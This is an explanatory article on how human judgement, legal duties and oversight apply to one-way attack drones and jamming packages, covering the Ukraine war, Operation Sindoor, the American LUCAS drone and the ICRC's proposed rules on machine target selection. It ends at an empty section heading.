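# Human judgement and oversight in one-way attack drones and combined drone and electronic-warfare packages

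## What one-way attack drones and jamming packages are

A one-way attack drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries a warhead and destroys itself when it strikes. News reports usually call it a kamikaze or suicide drone. Armed forces often use these drones alongside electronic warfare, the use of the radio spectrum to block, fake or locate an opponent's signals. Most one-way attack drones rely on radio, either to fix their position by satellite or to let a distant operator see and steer, so disrupting the radio signals may also remove human control over the attack. Designers have responded partly by automating more of the last seconds of flight, and much of the argument about human control of these weapons begins with that automation.

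A one-way attack drone's warhead is part of the aircraft, whereas larger armed drones such as the American Reaper fire a missile and fly home. Drone Wars' *Small drones, big problem* also treats loitering munitions, which can wait over an area before they attack, as only one type of one-way attack drone, a distinction that press coverage tends to blur. Researcher Dan Gettinger, whose work the article reviews, has catalogued more than 200 models, not all in operation, and traces the weapons' origins to the years when jet-powered target drones gave way to remotely piloted aircraft.

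### Four ways of directing the weapon

The simplest way to direct a drone to a target is for a planner to enter the target's coordinates before launch. The Iranian-designed Shahed-136, which Russia has used heavily against Ukraine, works this way in its basic form, and the defence news site TWZ describes it as a "fire and forget" weapon. This method suits fixed targets, such as a power station or a fuel depot. All the human judgement comes before launch, so if a bus full of civilians pulls up outside the depot an hour later, no operator will see it and turn the drone away.

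The operator of a drone steered by live video sees what its camera sees and flies it into the target, which is why soldiers call these aircraft first-person-view, or FPV, drones. A person has the target in view until almost the end. This requires a continuous radio link, and hills and buildings block radio, which limits the drone's range. TWZ puts the usual distance between operator and drone at about a dozen miles at most, and often far less. Relay aircraft can extend that range, but they add another link that can fail.

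A loitering munition under an operator's control circles an area and sends back pictures until the operator picks a target. The operator does not have to fly it continuously. *Operation SINDOOR* (2025), published by the Indian government's Press Information Bureau, defines loitering munitions as weapons that hover or circle "searching for a suitable target before attacking". The definition does not specify whether a person or a machine does the searching, and the term covers both kinds of weapon.

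Drones that home on radio emissions select their targets autonomously, in the plain sense that no person has marked the object they strike. A sensor on board picks up the signal of an air-defence radar, and the drone flies to the source. According to TWZ, the type originated in Israel, has existed for many years and needs no operator after launch. People still decide where to send the drone and what sort of signal it should respond to, but which radar it hits depends on which crew happens to be transmitting.

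These categories describe how drones are used more than they describe separate products. Some models carry both a camera and a radio-homing sensor, and a drone that an operator steers by video may also have software that takes over steering near the end of the flight.

### How widely armed forces use them

The heaviest documented use is in the war between Russia and Ukraine. *Russia uses 8,836 kamikaze drones against Ukraine in 24 hours* (Katola, 2026) reported 8,836 drones in one day at the start of December 2026 and more than 10,000 in one day in October. Only a small share of these can be long-range drones. *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026), a pseudonymous analyst's monthly tally, gives 6,421 Russian long-range launches for November, including decoys, or about 214 a day. The rest must be mostly short-range drones near the front. The long-range figure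 looks plausible, since an independent monitor published by Kyiv Dialogue recorded 5,744 long-range drone strikes in June 2026.

The best available figure for Ukrainian drones comes from Russia. Kommersant's *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026) adds up the Russian defence ministry's daily bulletins and counts more than 122,000 Ukrainian drones shot down since January, including 15,800 in November. The daily average rose from 118 at the start of the year to more than 500. The ministry reports only the drones it says it destroyed, and Owl Insight considers its data heavily manipulated because footage of successful strikes keeps appearing. The total is therefore little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate.

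*Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026), by the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, reports that short-range drones killed 68 civilians and injured 380 in October 2026, or 19 per cent of that month's civilian casualties. Long-range weapons caused 55 per cent, a figure that does not separate drones from missiles.

Use has also spread well beyond this war. The United States relied on expensive reusable drones for two decades, but CENTCOM's *U.S. Launches One-Way-Attack Drone Force in the Middle East* (2025) announced its first one-way attack squadron in the Middle East. The squadron flies LUCAS, a copy of the Shahed. DefenseScoop's *After first combat appearance, LUCAS drones ‘remain ready’* puts the price of each drone at $10,000 to $55,000, far less than many missiles.

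### What jamming and spoofing do, and what came in response

Jamming obscures a signal with noise, while spoofing replaces it with a false one. Either can affect a drone's navigation, its link to the operator, or both, and the consequences for human control depend on which is affected.

Signals from navigation satellites are very faint by the time they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can easily drown them out. A drone that loses them has to estimate its position from its own movement, and the error grows the longer it flies. Spoofing, which means sending false satellite signals, can be worse because the receiver keeps working normally while it calculates the wrong position. A drone bound for fixed coordinates may then come down somewhere that neither its planners nor the people who jammed it chose. Drones steered by video are much less affected, because the operator can see where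 the drone is going.

The operator needs a radio link that carries steering commands to the drone and pictures back, and losing either ends the operator's control. According to TWZ, a drone that loses contact usually either circles to try to regain it or returns to a set point. Either way the attack fails. The link is most fragile when the drone dives towards a target, because trees and buildings then block the signal even when nobody is jamming it. An opponent can also detect the radio transmissions, work out where the operator is and attack that position.

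One response to jamming was to replace the radio link with a hair-thin optical fibre that unreels behind the drone and carries commands and video. Russian units began flying these drones in 2024, followed by Ukrainian units. Because there is no radio link to jam, the operator keeps both the video and control until impact. However, the spool adds weight, the fibre can snag or snap, and its length limits the drone's range.

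Target lock instead removes the need for a link in the final part of the flight. A person marks an object on the screen, and the drone follows it to impact even if contact drops. The American Switchblade, a small loitering munition, has had this function for years, and TWZ regards it as an aid that makes a hit more likely. Small vehicle-mounted jammers have little effect on a locked drone, because it no longer needs instructions by the time it comes within their range. This resistance to jamming is the main military argument for more autonomy, but lawyers and diplomats dispute where following an object ends and choosing one begins. Developers are now going beyond target lock. UNN's *Без GPS и постоянной связи* (2026) describes artificial intelligence that helps drones navigate, recognise targets and correct their course under electronic warfare.

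Weapons that guide themselves in the final approach are much older than these drones. For decades, the Tomahawk cruise missile has compared the ground below it with stored images to find its way and its target. But planners choose a specific target before launch, and missiles of this class cost hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars each, which limits how often they are fired. Similar software now fits on drones that armed forces buy by the thousand.

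### The combined package

A combined package is a planned operation in which attack drones and electronic warfare work together, usually to open a way for other aircraft or missiles. This includes suppressing air defences by destroying radars and missile launchers or frightening their crews into switching off. Decoys, which can make up a large part of an attack, draw the defenders' attention and ammunition. Russia launched 5,131 Shahed-type drones in December 2025, about 40 per cent of them decoys, according to *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026). Jamming can also screen the attackers by hiding them from radar or disrupting the defenders' communications.

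India's four-day conflict with Pakistan in May 2025, which India calls Operation Sindoor, is among the better documented cases. Ladwig (2026), in *Battlefield Lessons of Operation Sindoor*, reconstructs it from official statements, satellite images and photographs of debris. On 7 May India struck militant sites without first suppressing Pakistan's air defences, and it appears to have lost at least two fighters. From 8 May it sent Israeli-made Harpy and Harop drones against radars, with Banshee target drones as decoys. Pakistani officials reported activity at about eleven sites, partial radar damage, four wounded soldiers and one civilian death. On 10 May India used decoys and anti-radar drones again, this time alongside cruise missiles aimed at air bases deep inside Pakistan. Ladwig concludes that expendable drones had taken over a dangerous job once done by crewed aircraft, and that this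 gave the later strikes more freedom.

It is harder to establish when and where India used jamming. The Press Information Bureau stated that the Indian air force "bypassed and jammed" Pakistan's Chinese-supplied air defences and finished its mission in 23 minutes. ThePrint's *IAF bypassed & jammed Pakistan’s China-supplied air defence systems on 7 May* dates the claimed jamming to the opening night, before the drones attacked the radars. There is therefore good evidence that India used drones and jamming in the same campaign, but rather less that it used them against the same radar at the same time. The Bureau also stated that India carried out all its strikes without losses, which is hard to reconcile with the wreckage that Ladwig cites.

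Analysts also disagree about how well the drones did. The Royal Australian Air Force's *The Four-Day Near-Peer Air War* accepts that they probably damaged at least one air-defence system, in Lahore. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Drones, Long-Range Anti-radiation Missiles, and the Next Indo-Pakistan Crisis* calls the number of systems neutralised "almost negligible" relative to the number of drones India launched.

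The elements of the American attack on Iran on 28 February 2026 were closer together in time. In the Department of War's briefing transcript, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, General Dan Caine describes cyber and space units moving first to blind Iran's sensors and communications. More than 100 aircraft, including electronic-attack aircraft and uncrewed platforms, followed in a single wave. A Central Command statement in The Washington Times (2026) lists Iranian air defences among the targets and confirms that American forces used one-way attack drones in combat for the first time in the operation, but it does not link the drones to particular targets.

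### In, on and out of the loop

People who debate these weapons classify them by what a person can still do once an attack is under way. A weapon has a human in the loop if a person must approve each attack, as the operator of a video-steered drone does by flying it into the target. It has a human on the loop if it can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. An example would be a loitering munition that alerts its operator to a target and attacks unless the operator cancels. It has a human out of the loop if nobody can approve or stop the attack once the weapon is active, as when a crew launches a radar-homing drone and has no link to it.

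These terms describe whether a person can intervene, but not how much thought went into choosing the target. A drone flying to fixed coordinates without a link cannot be recalled, yet a person chose its target, perhaps after days of study. A person on the loop can also supervise a weapon only while the link works. If a jammer cuts the link and the settings allow the weapon to continue, the human is out of the loop, even if no commander decided at that moment that this should happen.

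### Three legal duties

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies to an attack whether a human is in, on or out of the loop. Its main targeting rules are in the First Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. States that never joined the Protocol, including the United States, accept the core of those rules as customary law. The duties fall on the people who plan, order and carry out attacks.

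Distinction requires attackers to target only fighters and military objects, never civilians or civilian property. An operator watching a van through a drone's camera may strike it if it is carrying shells to a gun position, but not if it is carrying villagers to market.

Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. A commander who could lawfully send a drone at a supply truck on an empty road may have to hold back when the same truck is parked beside a crowded block of flats. Whether an attack is proportionate depends on what the commander could reasonably expect beforehand, not on how much harm it actually causes.

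Precaution means taking all feasible care to spare civilians. This includes checking the target, choosing weapons and timing that reduce harm, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. An operator who sees a few seconds before impact that the supposed army truck is an ambulance must steer the drone away if the link still allows it.

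## Which decisions people make in a strike, from planning to impact

Much of the judgement in a drone strike comes early. By the time an operator might steer a drone away from an ambulance, other people have decided what the attack is for, where and when it will happen, what counts as a target and how much harm to civilians the attacker will accept. In many strikes nobody can redirect the drone that late, and the early decisions may not make up for this. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College monograph that does not represent official policy, argues that debate about autonomous weapons focuses too much on what an operator can do after launch. It quotes Joseph Chapa, an air force officer who has worked on AI ethics, as saying that whether a human is in the loop "depends upon where we draw the loop".

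American practice is the best documented. Other forces divide the work differently, and a small drone crew near the front may complete several of the steps within a minute.

### Before launch

Political leaders and senior commanders set the aim of an operation and its rules of engagement, the orders that state when, where and against whom troops may use force. They work from intelligence assessments and political goals, usually without a particular target in mind. The rules can prohibit strikes on some kinds of target or require a senior officer's approval for some strikes. Deveraux proposes similar limits for autonomous weapons, plus a checklist for planners to complete for each mission, because most restrictions make sense only for a particular operation. Commanders can tighten the rules at any time, but the change will not affect a drone already flying without a communications link.

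The commander of the operation and a planning staff then choose the area and the time, using maps, reports of enemy positions and whatever they know about civilian movement. For a drone steered by video, this choice only brings the operator within reach of possible targets. For a weapon that finds its own target, it may be the most important human decision in the strike, because it determines what can come within the sensor's range. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that selected and hit a target itself but relied on a map drawn by a person. That person's judgement in drawing the map could be only as good as their knowledge of what would be in the area.

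Who identifies the target depends on whether it can move. For a fixed target such as a fuel depot, analysts may study satellite images for weeks before a planner enters the coordinates. That gives them time to be careful, but the information can go out of date. The United States mistakenly struck a girls' school early in its 2026 war with Iran, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* attributes the error to reportedly outdated data that labelled the school a military facility. Whatever weapon hit the school, a drone flying to fixed coordinates would not correct such an error.

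An operator usually identifies a vehicle or gun crew from live video, sometimes with help from software. Ukraine's Avengers platform analyses drone and camera footage and can pick out up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*. People still validate these identifications and decide which targets justify using a scarce munition. With a radio-homing drone, planners identify only a class of signal and where they expect to find it.

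The commander who can approve the strike also has to judge the likely civilian harm, normally with advice from lawyers and intelligence staff. They consider the size of the warhead, the surrounding buildings and how many people are likely to be nearby at that hour. This judgement has to stay accurate until impact, which can be hours after launch. A propeller-driven Shahed flies at roughly 115 miles an hour, so a 500-mile flight takes more than four hours, and a car park that was empty at launch may be full when the drone arrives. An operator with live video can repeat the assessment on the way in, but the camera has a narrow view and may show a target truck clearly without showing the people behind the wall next to it.

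Finally, a commander or a delegated officer authorises the launch. Deveraux argues that when a trained and certified staff has planned a lawful attack, the planning supplies the human judgement needed to launch an autonomous weapon, as it does for other munitions. Deveraux also warns against reserving this authority for officers more senior than necessary. Critics of autonomous weapons would want more human judgement than that, but if a drone has no communications link, the launch is the last point at which a person can stop the attack.

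### After launch

Confirming a target means checking that the object ahead is the one the attacker meant to hit. The operator of a video-steered drone compares what is on the screen with the order and any description from scouts. With target lock, the operator confirms the target by marking it. A loitering munition gives its operator more time to look, and perhaps to ask a commander. No person confirms the target of a radio-homing drone.

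In Ukraine, fully autonomous attack remains rare. The Cipher Brief describes most systems as having an operator in or on the loop, with automation handling the final approach, navigation through jamming or collision avoidance. It contrasts these with Ukraine's Octopus interceptor, which destroys incoming drones without anyone approving each interception. A defender facing a mass attack has little time for approvals, and the Octopus's targets are uncrewed aircraft, so this case gives only limited support for letting a machine choose a truck or a building as a target.

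To abort an attack, an operator needs a working link, enough time to act and somewhere to send the drone. Unless the drone model can return, the operator has to bring it down, with a live warhead, where it will do little harm. That may be easy over open fields, but over a city the operator may have seconds to compare the danger at the target with the danger somewhere else.

Assessment comes after impact, which destroys the attacking drone's camera. Commanders and analysts therefore rely on another drone, satellite images, intercepted messages or reports from the ground to decide whether the strike worked, whether to attack again and whether it hurt civilians. They can use what they learn to change the next strike. Deveraux recommends formal reporting and investigation of unintended attacks, possibly with a database like the one the US military keeps for aviation mishaps. Without such a system,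 a unit may never learn that its maps were old or that its software kept confusing two kinds of vehicle.

The table compares the four kinds of drone in their basic forms. A model with an extra sensor or link can fit more than one column.

| Decision | Fixed coordinates | Steered by live video | Loitering munition under an operator | Homing on radio emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the object | Planner, before launch | Operator, often during flight | Operator, during flight | The weapon, within limits that planners set |
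| Information behind the choice | Intelligence and images, possibly days old | Live video | Live video, usually with more time to watch | Expected radar positions and signal type |
| Who judges civilian harm | Commander and staff, before launch | Commander sets limits; operator applies them to the scene | Commander sets limits; operator applies them and may consult | Commander and staff, for the whole search area |
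| Who confirms the target in flight | Nobody | Operator | Operator | Nobody; the sensor matches a signal |
| Can a person abort after launch? | No | Yes, while the link works | Yes, while the link works | No |
| Effect of losing the operator's link | None, because there is no link | Attack usually fails, unless the drone has target lock | Depends on the setting chosen beforehand | None, because there is no link |
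| Who assesses the result | Analysts, from other sources | Crew and analysts, from other sources | Crew and analysts, from other sources | Analysts, who must also establish what the drone hit |

### Who decides about jamming

Electronic warfare has its own chain of approval, parallel to the one for the drones. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electromagnetic Spectrum Operations* (2020), the American doctrine, a regional commander sets the policy for using the radio spectrum, obtains clearance from host countries and authorises forces to transmit. The commander usually delegates coordination to the head of a specialist staff cell. The cell combines units' requests to transmit into one plan and, once the commander has approved it, turns it into operating instructions.

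The doctrine centralises planning but leaves execution to lower levels. A senior officer therefore authorises jamming in a given area, while the jammer's crew may decide exactly when to switch it on. Both decisions depend on information about who is using which frequencies, including neutral and civilian users, and this information changes quickly and is never complete.

*The Joint Restricted Frequency List*, an appendix to an older US Army manual, describes a list of frequencies that a force's own jammers must not target, arranged by time and place. The list has three categories. Taboo frequencies, which include distress channels, are too important for friendly forces ever to jam deliberately. Guarded frequencies are enemy channels that intelligence staff want to keep listening to. Protected frequencies are those that friendly units need for a particular operation, and would normally include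 a drone's control link.

These categories reflect competing needs within the same headquarters. Intelligence officers want to listen to enemy communications, the operations staff may want to silence them, and the communications staff has to keep everyone else connected. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3320.01A* (2002), an instruction the Pentagon has since replaced, the communications staff compiled the list from all three groups' requests, but the operations director had to approve it, so the officer responsible for the fighting made the final decision on which signals to spare.

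A list of this kind works best when friendly and enemy forces use different frequencies. Small drones on opposing sides often rely on similar commercial radio parts, so a jammer that stops the enemy's drones may also stop friendly ones. Planners can separate jamming and drone flights by place, time or frequency. If they cannot, they have to decide whether the jamming or the flights matter more. Jamming satellite navigation creates the same problem because it affects every receiver in the area that depends on it, including civilian ones.

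Crews have long used jammers that detect a signal and respond without a person approving each transmission, and developers are now combining this with autonomous flight. *L3Harris and Shield AI complete first autonomous DiSCO EW drone flight* (Singsit, 2026) reports the first live flight trial, in July 2026, of DiSCO (Distributed Spectrum Collaboration and Operations). As such systems spread, people will probably control jamming much as they control the launch of a radio-homing drone. They will set the area, the time and the forbidden signals, and software will choose among the remaining signals. Jamming differs in that a crew that realises it is jamming the wrong thing can stop the interference at once by switching off the transmitter, although a drone that has already gone astray may not recover.

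### What a drone does when its link is lost

Someone decides in advance how a drone will behave when it loses contact, even if only by accepting the manufacturer's default. Designers set the options, the armed force that buys the drone can forbid some of them, and a commander or crew may choose among the rest for a particular mission. Armed forces rarely publish these settings, so outsiders know much less about them than about who can authorise a launch.

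The most cautious setting for a lost link is to abort, whether by circling, turning back or coming down in a place that the planners chose. No attack then goes ahead without a person, but anyone who can jam the link can also stop the attack. Under a second setting, the drone continues to coordinates that a planner entered before launch. This makes sense for a bridge but very little sense for a lorry, which can move. A drone with target lock can also continue towards an object that its operator marked before contact failed. A drone with suitable software could search for a target by itself, which is the setting that opponents of autonomous weapons most want to forbid.

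These settings differ in how old the last human judgement about the target is at impact. It may be a few seconds old after target lock, and hours or days old when the drone flies to coordinates. If the drone searches for a target itself, people have judged only the area and the kind of thing to look for, not that particular object. Only a recent judgement can take account of an ambulance that has just arrived, though a careful decision made yesterday may well be better than a hurried one made five seconds before impact.

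The same setting can also have different results depending on when the link fails. A drone set to "continue" may be heading for a tank the operator has already marked, or may have only just launched and have no marked target. A force could reasonably choose to abort before a target is marked and to continue afterwards. When the drone loses contact, it may also be unable to distinguish enemy jamming from a hill, a broken radio or a friendly jammer, so a setting that planners chose for enemy jamming will apply in the other cases as well.

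### One package from plan to impact

In an invented example, a radar and a mobile missile launcher protect an ammunition depot. The attack plan includes jamming, a radio-homing drone for the radar, several drones that will fly to the depot's coordinates, and one video-steered drone with target lock for the launcher.

The day before the strike, a senior commander approves the aim and the rules. Analysts confirm that the depot is in use. Lawyers and planners assess the danger to a nearby village and choose a time when the road should be empty. The spectrum staff approves the jamming and protects the frequency of the video-steered drone. Up to this point, anyone in the chain can raise an objection, and the commander can cancel the attack.

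After the crews launch the drones, nobody can stop the whole package. Suppose that twenty minutes later a scout reports a bus full of civilians broken down at the depot gate. The commander can stop the jamming and turn back the video-steered drone, but nobody can recall the radio-homing drone or the drones flying to the depot. The radio-homing drone may lose its target if the enemy crew switches off its radar, but the commander does not control that decision.

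The last chance to stop the attack on the depot was therefore at launch, some time before the bus broke down. The attack on the launcher can be stopped much later. The operator finds the launcher on the screen, checks the road and marks the launcher. The operator can still steer the drone away until contact drops, after which the drone follows the launcher by itself and nobody can stop it.

The link might drop because of enemy jamming, but also because the force's own jammer has drifted outside its approved area or someone left the link's frequency off the list of protected frequencies. In the last two cases, the jammer's crew has ended the operator's control without knowing it, and only that crew could restore it, by switching the jammer off. Approval of the jamming therefore affects control of the strike, and a plan that treats jamming only as support for the drones can miss that it also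 sets the deadline for calling them off.

### Russia's Shahed-type drones with video links

Some Russian Shaheds now carry cameras and radios that relay signals from one aircraft to another, forming a mesh network. Through this network, a distant operator can receive live video and send commands, so the drone no longer has to rely only on preset coordinates. This gives the operator almost as much control as the pilot of a small FPV drone has.

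Russia has contributed mostly footage to the public record. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes a video that Russian forces released on 29 September 2026 of a strike on the Inkom business centre in Kyiv. It shows a drone under control and transmitting pictures despite the electronic warfare systems around the city. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president on defence technology, said that one drone hit the building while another circled above, relaying the signal and filming. A source in Ukraine's defence ministry told Moroziuk that the Russians were operating these aircraft "essentially like FPV" drones.

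Those explanations come from one side in the war, but physical evidence supports them. *Russia Equips Shaheds With Chinese Mesh Modems, Making Them FPV-Capable*, published by the Ukrainian government outlet UNITED24 Media, describes wreckage suggesting that operators can steer Shaheds in flight. Herts (2026), in *Дрони стають мережею*, summarises a study by the British consultancy Calibre Defence that puts the range of live control at roughly 150 to 175 kilometres. Russian operators have used live control over Dnipro, about 100 kilometres from the front, and have directed strikes on Kyiv through radio towers along Belarus's border with Ukraine. Much deeper inside Ukraine, drones that rely on this network presumably navigate by coordinates instead.

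Jamming and similar disruption create pressure for better communications as well as for autonomy. Some Russian drones used Starlink, the American satellite internet service, until its owner SpaceX blocked unauthorised terminals in early February 2026. Russia had begun fitting mesh radios in 2025, and it came to depend on them more after the cut-off. So at least one Russian response to losing a link was to pay several times more for another. According to Herts, the radios cost $2,000 to $12,000 each, against a little over $400 for a cheap Starlink terminal, and Ukrainian jammers cannot yet suppress them reliably.

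Russia has good military reasons to want a person steering, since a person can find moving targets and correct a drone's aim, so the use of live operators should not be taken as a sign of restraint. Moroziuk describes operators hunting civilian infrastructure in Kyiv. A live operator makes a strike more deliberate, which protects civilians only if the operator is trying to spare them. The footage and wreckage show that someone can steer these drones almost to impact, but they do not show who approves the targets, whether anyone assesses civilian harm, or what the drones do when the network fails.

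### The American LUCAS

Officials often call LUCAS, the American copy of the Shahed, "autonomous" but explain little about what they mean. When CENTCOM announced its LUCAS squadron in December 2025, it said the drones were "designed to operate autonomously" but did not say which decisions people would make. The phrase could cover anything from flying a preset route to choosing a target. At a Senate hearing in March 2026, senators pressed Major General Steve Marks, who directs the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, on how LUCAS uses artificial intelligence. He said the answer would have to wait for a classified setting, according to The Washington Times (2026).

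A defence official later told NOTUS, in a statement about military AI generally, that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official did not clearly promise that a person would approve each attack. If choosing the coordinates counts as the critical decision, a drone could strike hours later with nobody watching and the statement would still be true.

Photographs provide somewhat firmer evidence. The War Zone's *American Shahed-136 Clones Sent To Middle East Have Satellite Datalinks, Swarming Capabilities* identified two versions of LUCAS in official pictures. One appears suited to fixed targets. The other has what looks like a movable camera and a satellite link, which would let an operator redirect it after launch and attack moving targets. The pictures do not show how crews used either version in combat.

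There is little information on how the US military used LUCAS drones in Iran. The wider operation targeted air defences, command facilities, launch sites and airfields, according to Defense News' *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone* (2026). Many of these do not move, so drones flying to coordinates could have attacked them. Newdick (2026), in *U.S. Military’s Shahed-136 Kamikaze Drone Clone Is Getting Hivemind Swarming Capability*, reports that the drones in Iran flew without the "AI pilot" software that the Pentagon now plans to install. Even Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who had pushed for the weapon, did not know how the military had used it there. He told Altman (2026), in *How America’s Shahed-136 Kamikaze Drone Clone Suddenly Became An “Indispensable” Weapon*, that the missions LUCAS can fly are "a software question as much as a hardware question".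 A software update could therefore change the human role without changing how the drone looks.

Public accounts disagree most sharply about what happens under jamming. The Washington Times reports that LUCAS can complete its route and carry out a potentially lethal strike without human oversight. Lauren Kahn, a researcher who helped develop the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, told the paper that LUCAS "is not an autonomous weapon system", although some of its functions are autonomous. These accounts are compatible, because a drone can continue to a place a person selected and strike it unsupervised without having chosen the target itself. On the public evidence, that is the most plausible description of LUCAS in Iran, and there is no good evidence that it chose its own targets.

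The planned software may make the distinction harder to maintain. Shield AI, which supplies it, says its Hivemind program will let LUCAS drones "sense, decide, and act independently, without human intervention" (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon selects Shield AI to plug swarm software into LUCAS drone*, 2026). In the same announcement, one operator commands the whole group. Newdick, however, reports that people keep authority over strike decisions and can redirect the drones at any time, while the software handles navigation and coordination. Brandon Tseng, Shield AI's president, compared the decision to launching a cruise missile, after which the software helps carry it out. By that comparison, a person might approve the strike at launch and not again before impact.

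Shield AI planned to demonstrate one operator directing a group of LUCAS drones in autumn 2026. The government would decide whether to field the software. The operator's promised ability to intervene at any time depends on communications. Newdick explains that a few drones with satellite terminals could connect a whole group to its operator. If those few lose contact, the operator may no longer be able to recall any drone in the group, and the lost-link setting someone chose before launch will apply to all of them.

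## The case for binding rules on machine target selection

A drone that loses its link and then searches for a target on its own may strike something that no person has looked at. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants a treaty to govern weapons that can do this. So do Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, and most of the governments that took part in United Nations talks on the subject in November 2026.

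The proposed rules would let armed forces keep many of these weapons. "The aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons", according to the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) gives the fullest version of the legal argument. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after someone activates it, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. The weapon strikes when sensor readings match a "target profile", a general description such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle. This definition covers landmines, as a crude example, and some loitering munitions. The ICRC excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target someone has already defined, though others dispute this boundary.

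### The proposed two-part rule

The treaty would ban autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot understand, predict and explain, and those that target people directly. Other autonomous weapons would remain lawful, but they could attack only objects that are military by nature, only where no civilians are present, and within limits on duration, area and number of strikes. A person would have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off, as far as that is feasible. Where it is not, the weapon would have to destroy or disable itself.

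An object can become a lawful target because of its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank or a military radar is, in legal terms, "military by nature", but a bus qualifies by use, and only while it is carrying soldiers.

Applied to one-way attack drones, the proposal would work roughly as follows.

| What the drone does | Does the rule apply? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flies to coordinates that a planner entered | No | Existing law only |
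| Follows an operator's steering or target lock | No, on the ICRC's definition | Existing law only |
| Homes on military radars | Yes | Lawful within the limits |
| Searches for tanks or missile launchers | Yes | Lawful within the limits, if its effects are predictable |
| Searches for ordinary trucks or vans | Yes | Unlawful, because these are military only by use |
| Searches for people | Yes | Unlawful |

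The proposal would not cover most of the drones now killing civilians in Ukraine, because a person picks the target by steering the drone or entering coordinates. The ICRC is mainly concerned about where the technology is heading. According to its position paper, armed forces generally use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, usually away from civilians and with an operator who can intervene. This practice is still fairly cautious, and a treaty would turn much of it into law before cheap loitering munitions erode it.

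### Legal judgement in context

Software can measure and sort, but a commander has to decide whether an attack is lawful, which requires knowing something about the particular target and its surroundings. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon does not know which object will trigger it, or exactly when and where. The ICRC concludes that this person must judge in advance every strike the weapon could carry out, across the whole area and for as long as it is active.

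Nobody can judge an attack in advance if the weapon might hit anything. Limits on target, area, duration and scale are meant to make that judgement possible by reducing what the commander has to foresee. A planner might know what a drone will find if it searches a known launcher site for twenty minutes, but is mostly guessing if the drone searches a whole district for six hours.

The limit on target type deals with objects whose legal status changes, such as a bus that soldiers use for one journey. An operator who has been watching the bus may know when soldiers are aboard, but its shape is the same either way. A drone that searches for utility trucks that soldiers have adapted could just as easily hit similar trucks full of people fleeing the fighting. A tank is much less likely to change status between launch and impact.

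People change status faster than vehicles do. A soldier who surrenders or collapses from a wound becomes protected within seconds, and there is no agreed signal for surrender. Even the white flag is ambiguous. The ICRC lists the United States and Canada among the states that read it as a wish to negotiate, and Belgium and France among those that read it as surrender. A soldier laying down a rifle and raising both hands may look to a sensor much like one about to shoulder it. Status can also depend on motive. A civilian stealing weapons from a base is a lawful target during the theft if the aim is to help the enemy, but not if the aim is to sell them.

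One objection is that people get these things wrong too, especially when they are tired and watching a poor picture. The ICRC accepts that such judgements are hard for people, but argues that a person can respond to a signal nobody thought to list beforehand, whereas a target profile contains only what its designers put there. This argument is persuasive about surrender but less so about a column of tanks on an empty road, which is one reason the proposal treats people and tanks differently.

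The ICRC argues that the duty of precaution may already require an attacker to use a different weapon if doing so is feasible and would reduce civilian harm by letting a person intervene. On this reading, a unit with fibre-optic drones available could not justify sending a drone that picks its own target by citing enemy jamming alone. It would have to explain why a fibre-optic drone was unsuitable, perhaps because the target was out of range.

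The limit on civilian presence is the most demanding. If one of the drones that India sent against Pakistan's air defences in 2025 had selected its own target with civilians nearby, the proposed treaty would have forbidden the strike, even if the expected harm was small and the strike was proportionate under existing law. The ICRC itself accepts that existing law lets a commander who sends loitering weapons against radars weigh each strike in light of the wider attack on the air-defence system. The treaty would therefore prohibit some attacks that are lawful today, and air forces would understandably resist it.

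### Predictability

A user who cannot anticipate what a weapon will do cannot meaningfully aim it at a military target. The ICRC calls using such a weapon "blind firing" and considers these weapons unlawful under existing law. It is most worried about opaque software, machine learning that can change how a weapon selects targets after an attack has begun, and swarms whose members interact in ways their designers did not plan. With a complex swarm, a commander might know only the probability of each outcome.

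How far this ban would reach depends on what counts as unpredictable. The position paper names weapons that use machine learning as likely examples, which could cover most modern image-recognition software. Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the heads of both organisations describing machine learning as "fundamentally unpredictable software which writes itself". That is a poor description of a program that developers train, test and then freeze before use, because a frozen program gives the same answer to the same image every time. But its developers may be unable to explain the answer, and it may fail on scenes unlike those in its training data. War produces many such scenes, some created by an enemy trying to fool the software. A good deal of this software might pass if the treaty required only reliable performance in tests,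 but much of it would fail if users also had to be able to explain each result.

For a one-way attack drone, the user would have to understand the sensors, the target profile and how darkness, bad weather, jamming and decoys affect both. In a combined package, this includes jamming by the user's own side. Spoofing also weakens the limit on where a drone may operate, because it can lead the drone out of its approved zone undetected. A planner who relies on that limit therefore needs some confidence that the drone can stay inside the zone when an opponent interferes with navigation.

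States would also have to repeat their legal review of a weapon after any change that affects how it selects or attacks targets. An update like the one planned for LUCAS would need a new review if it made such a change.

### Human dignity

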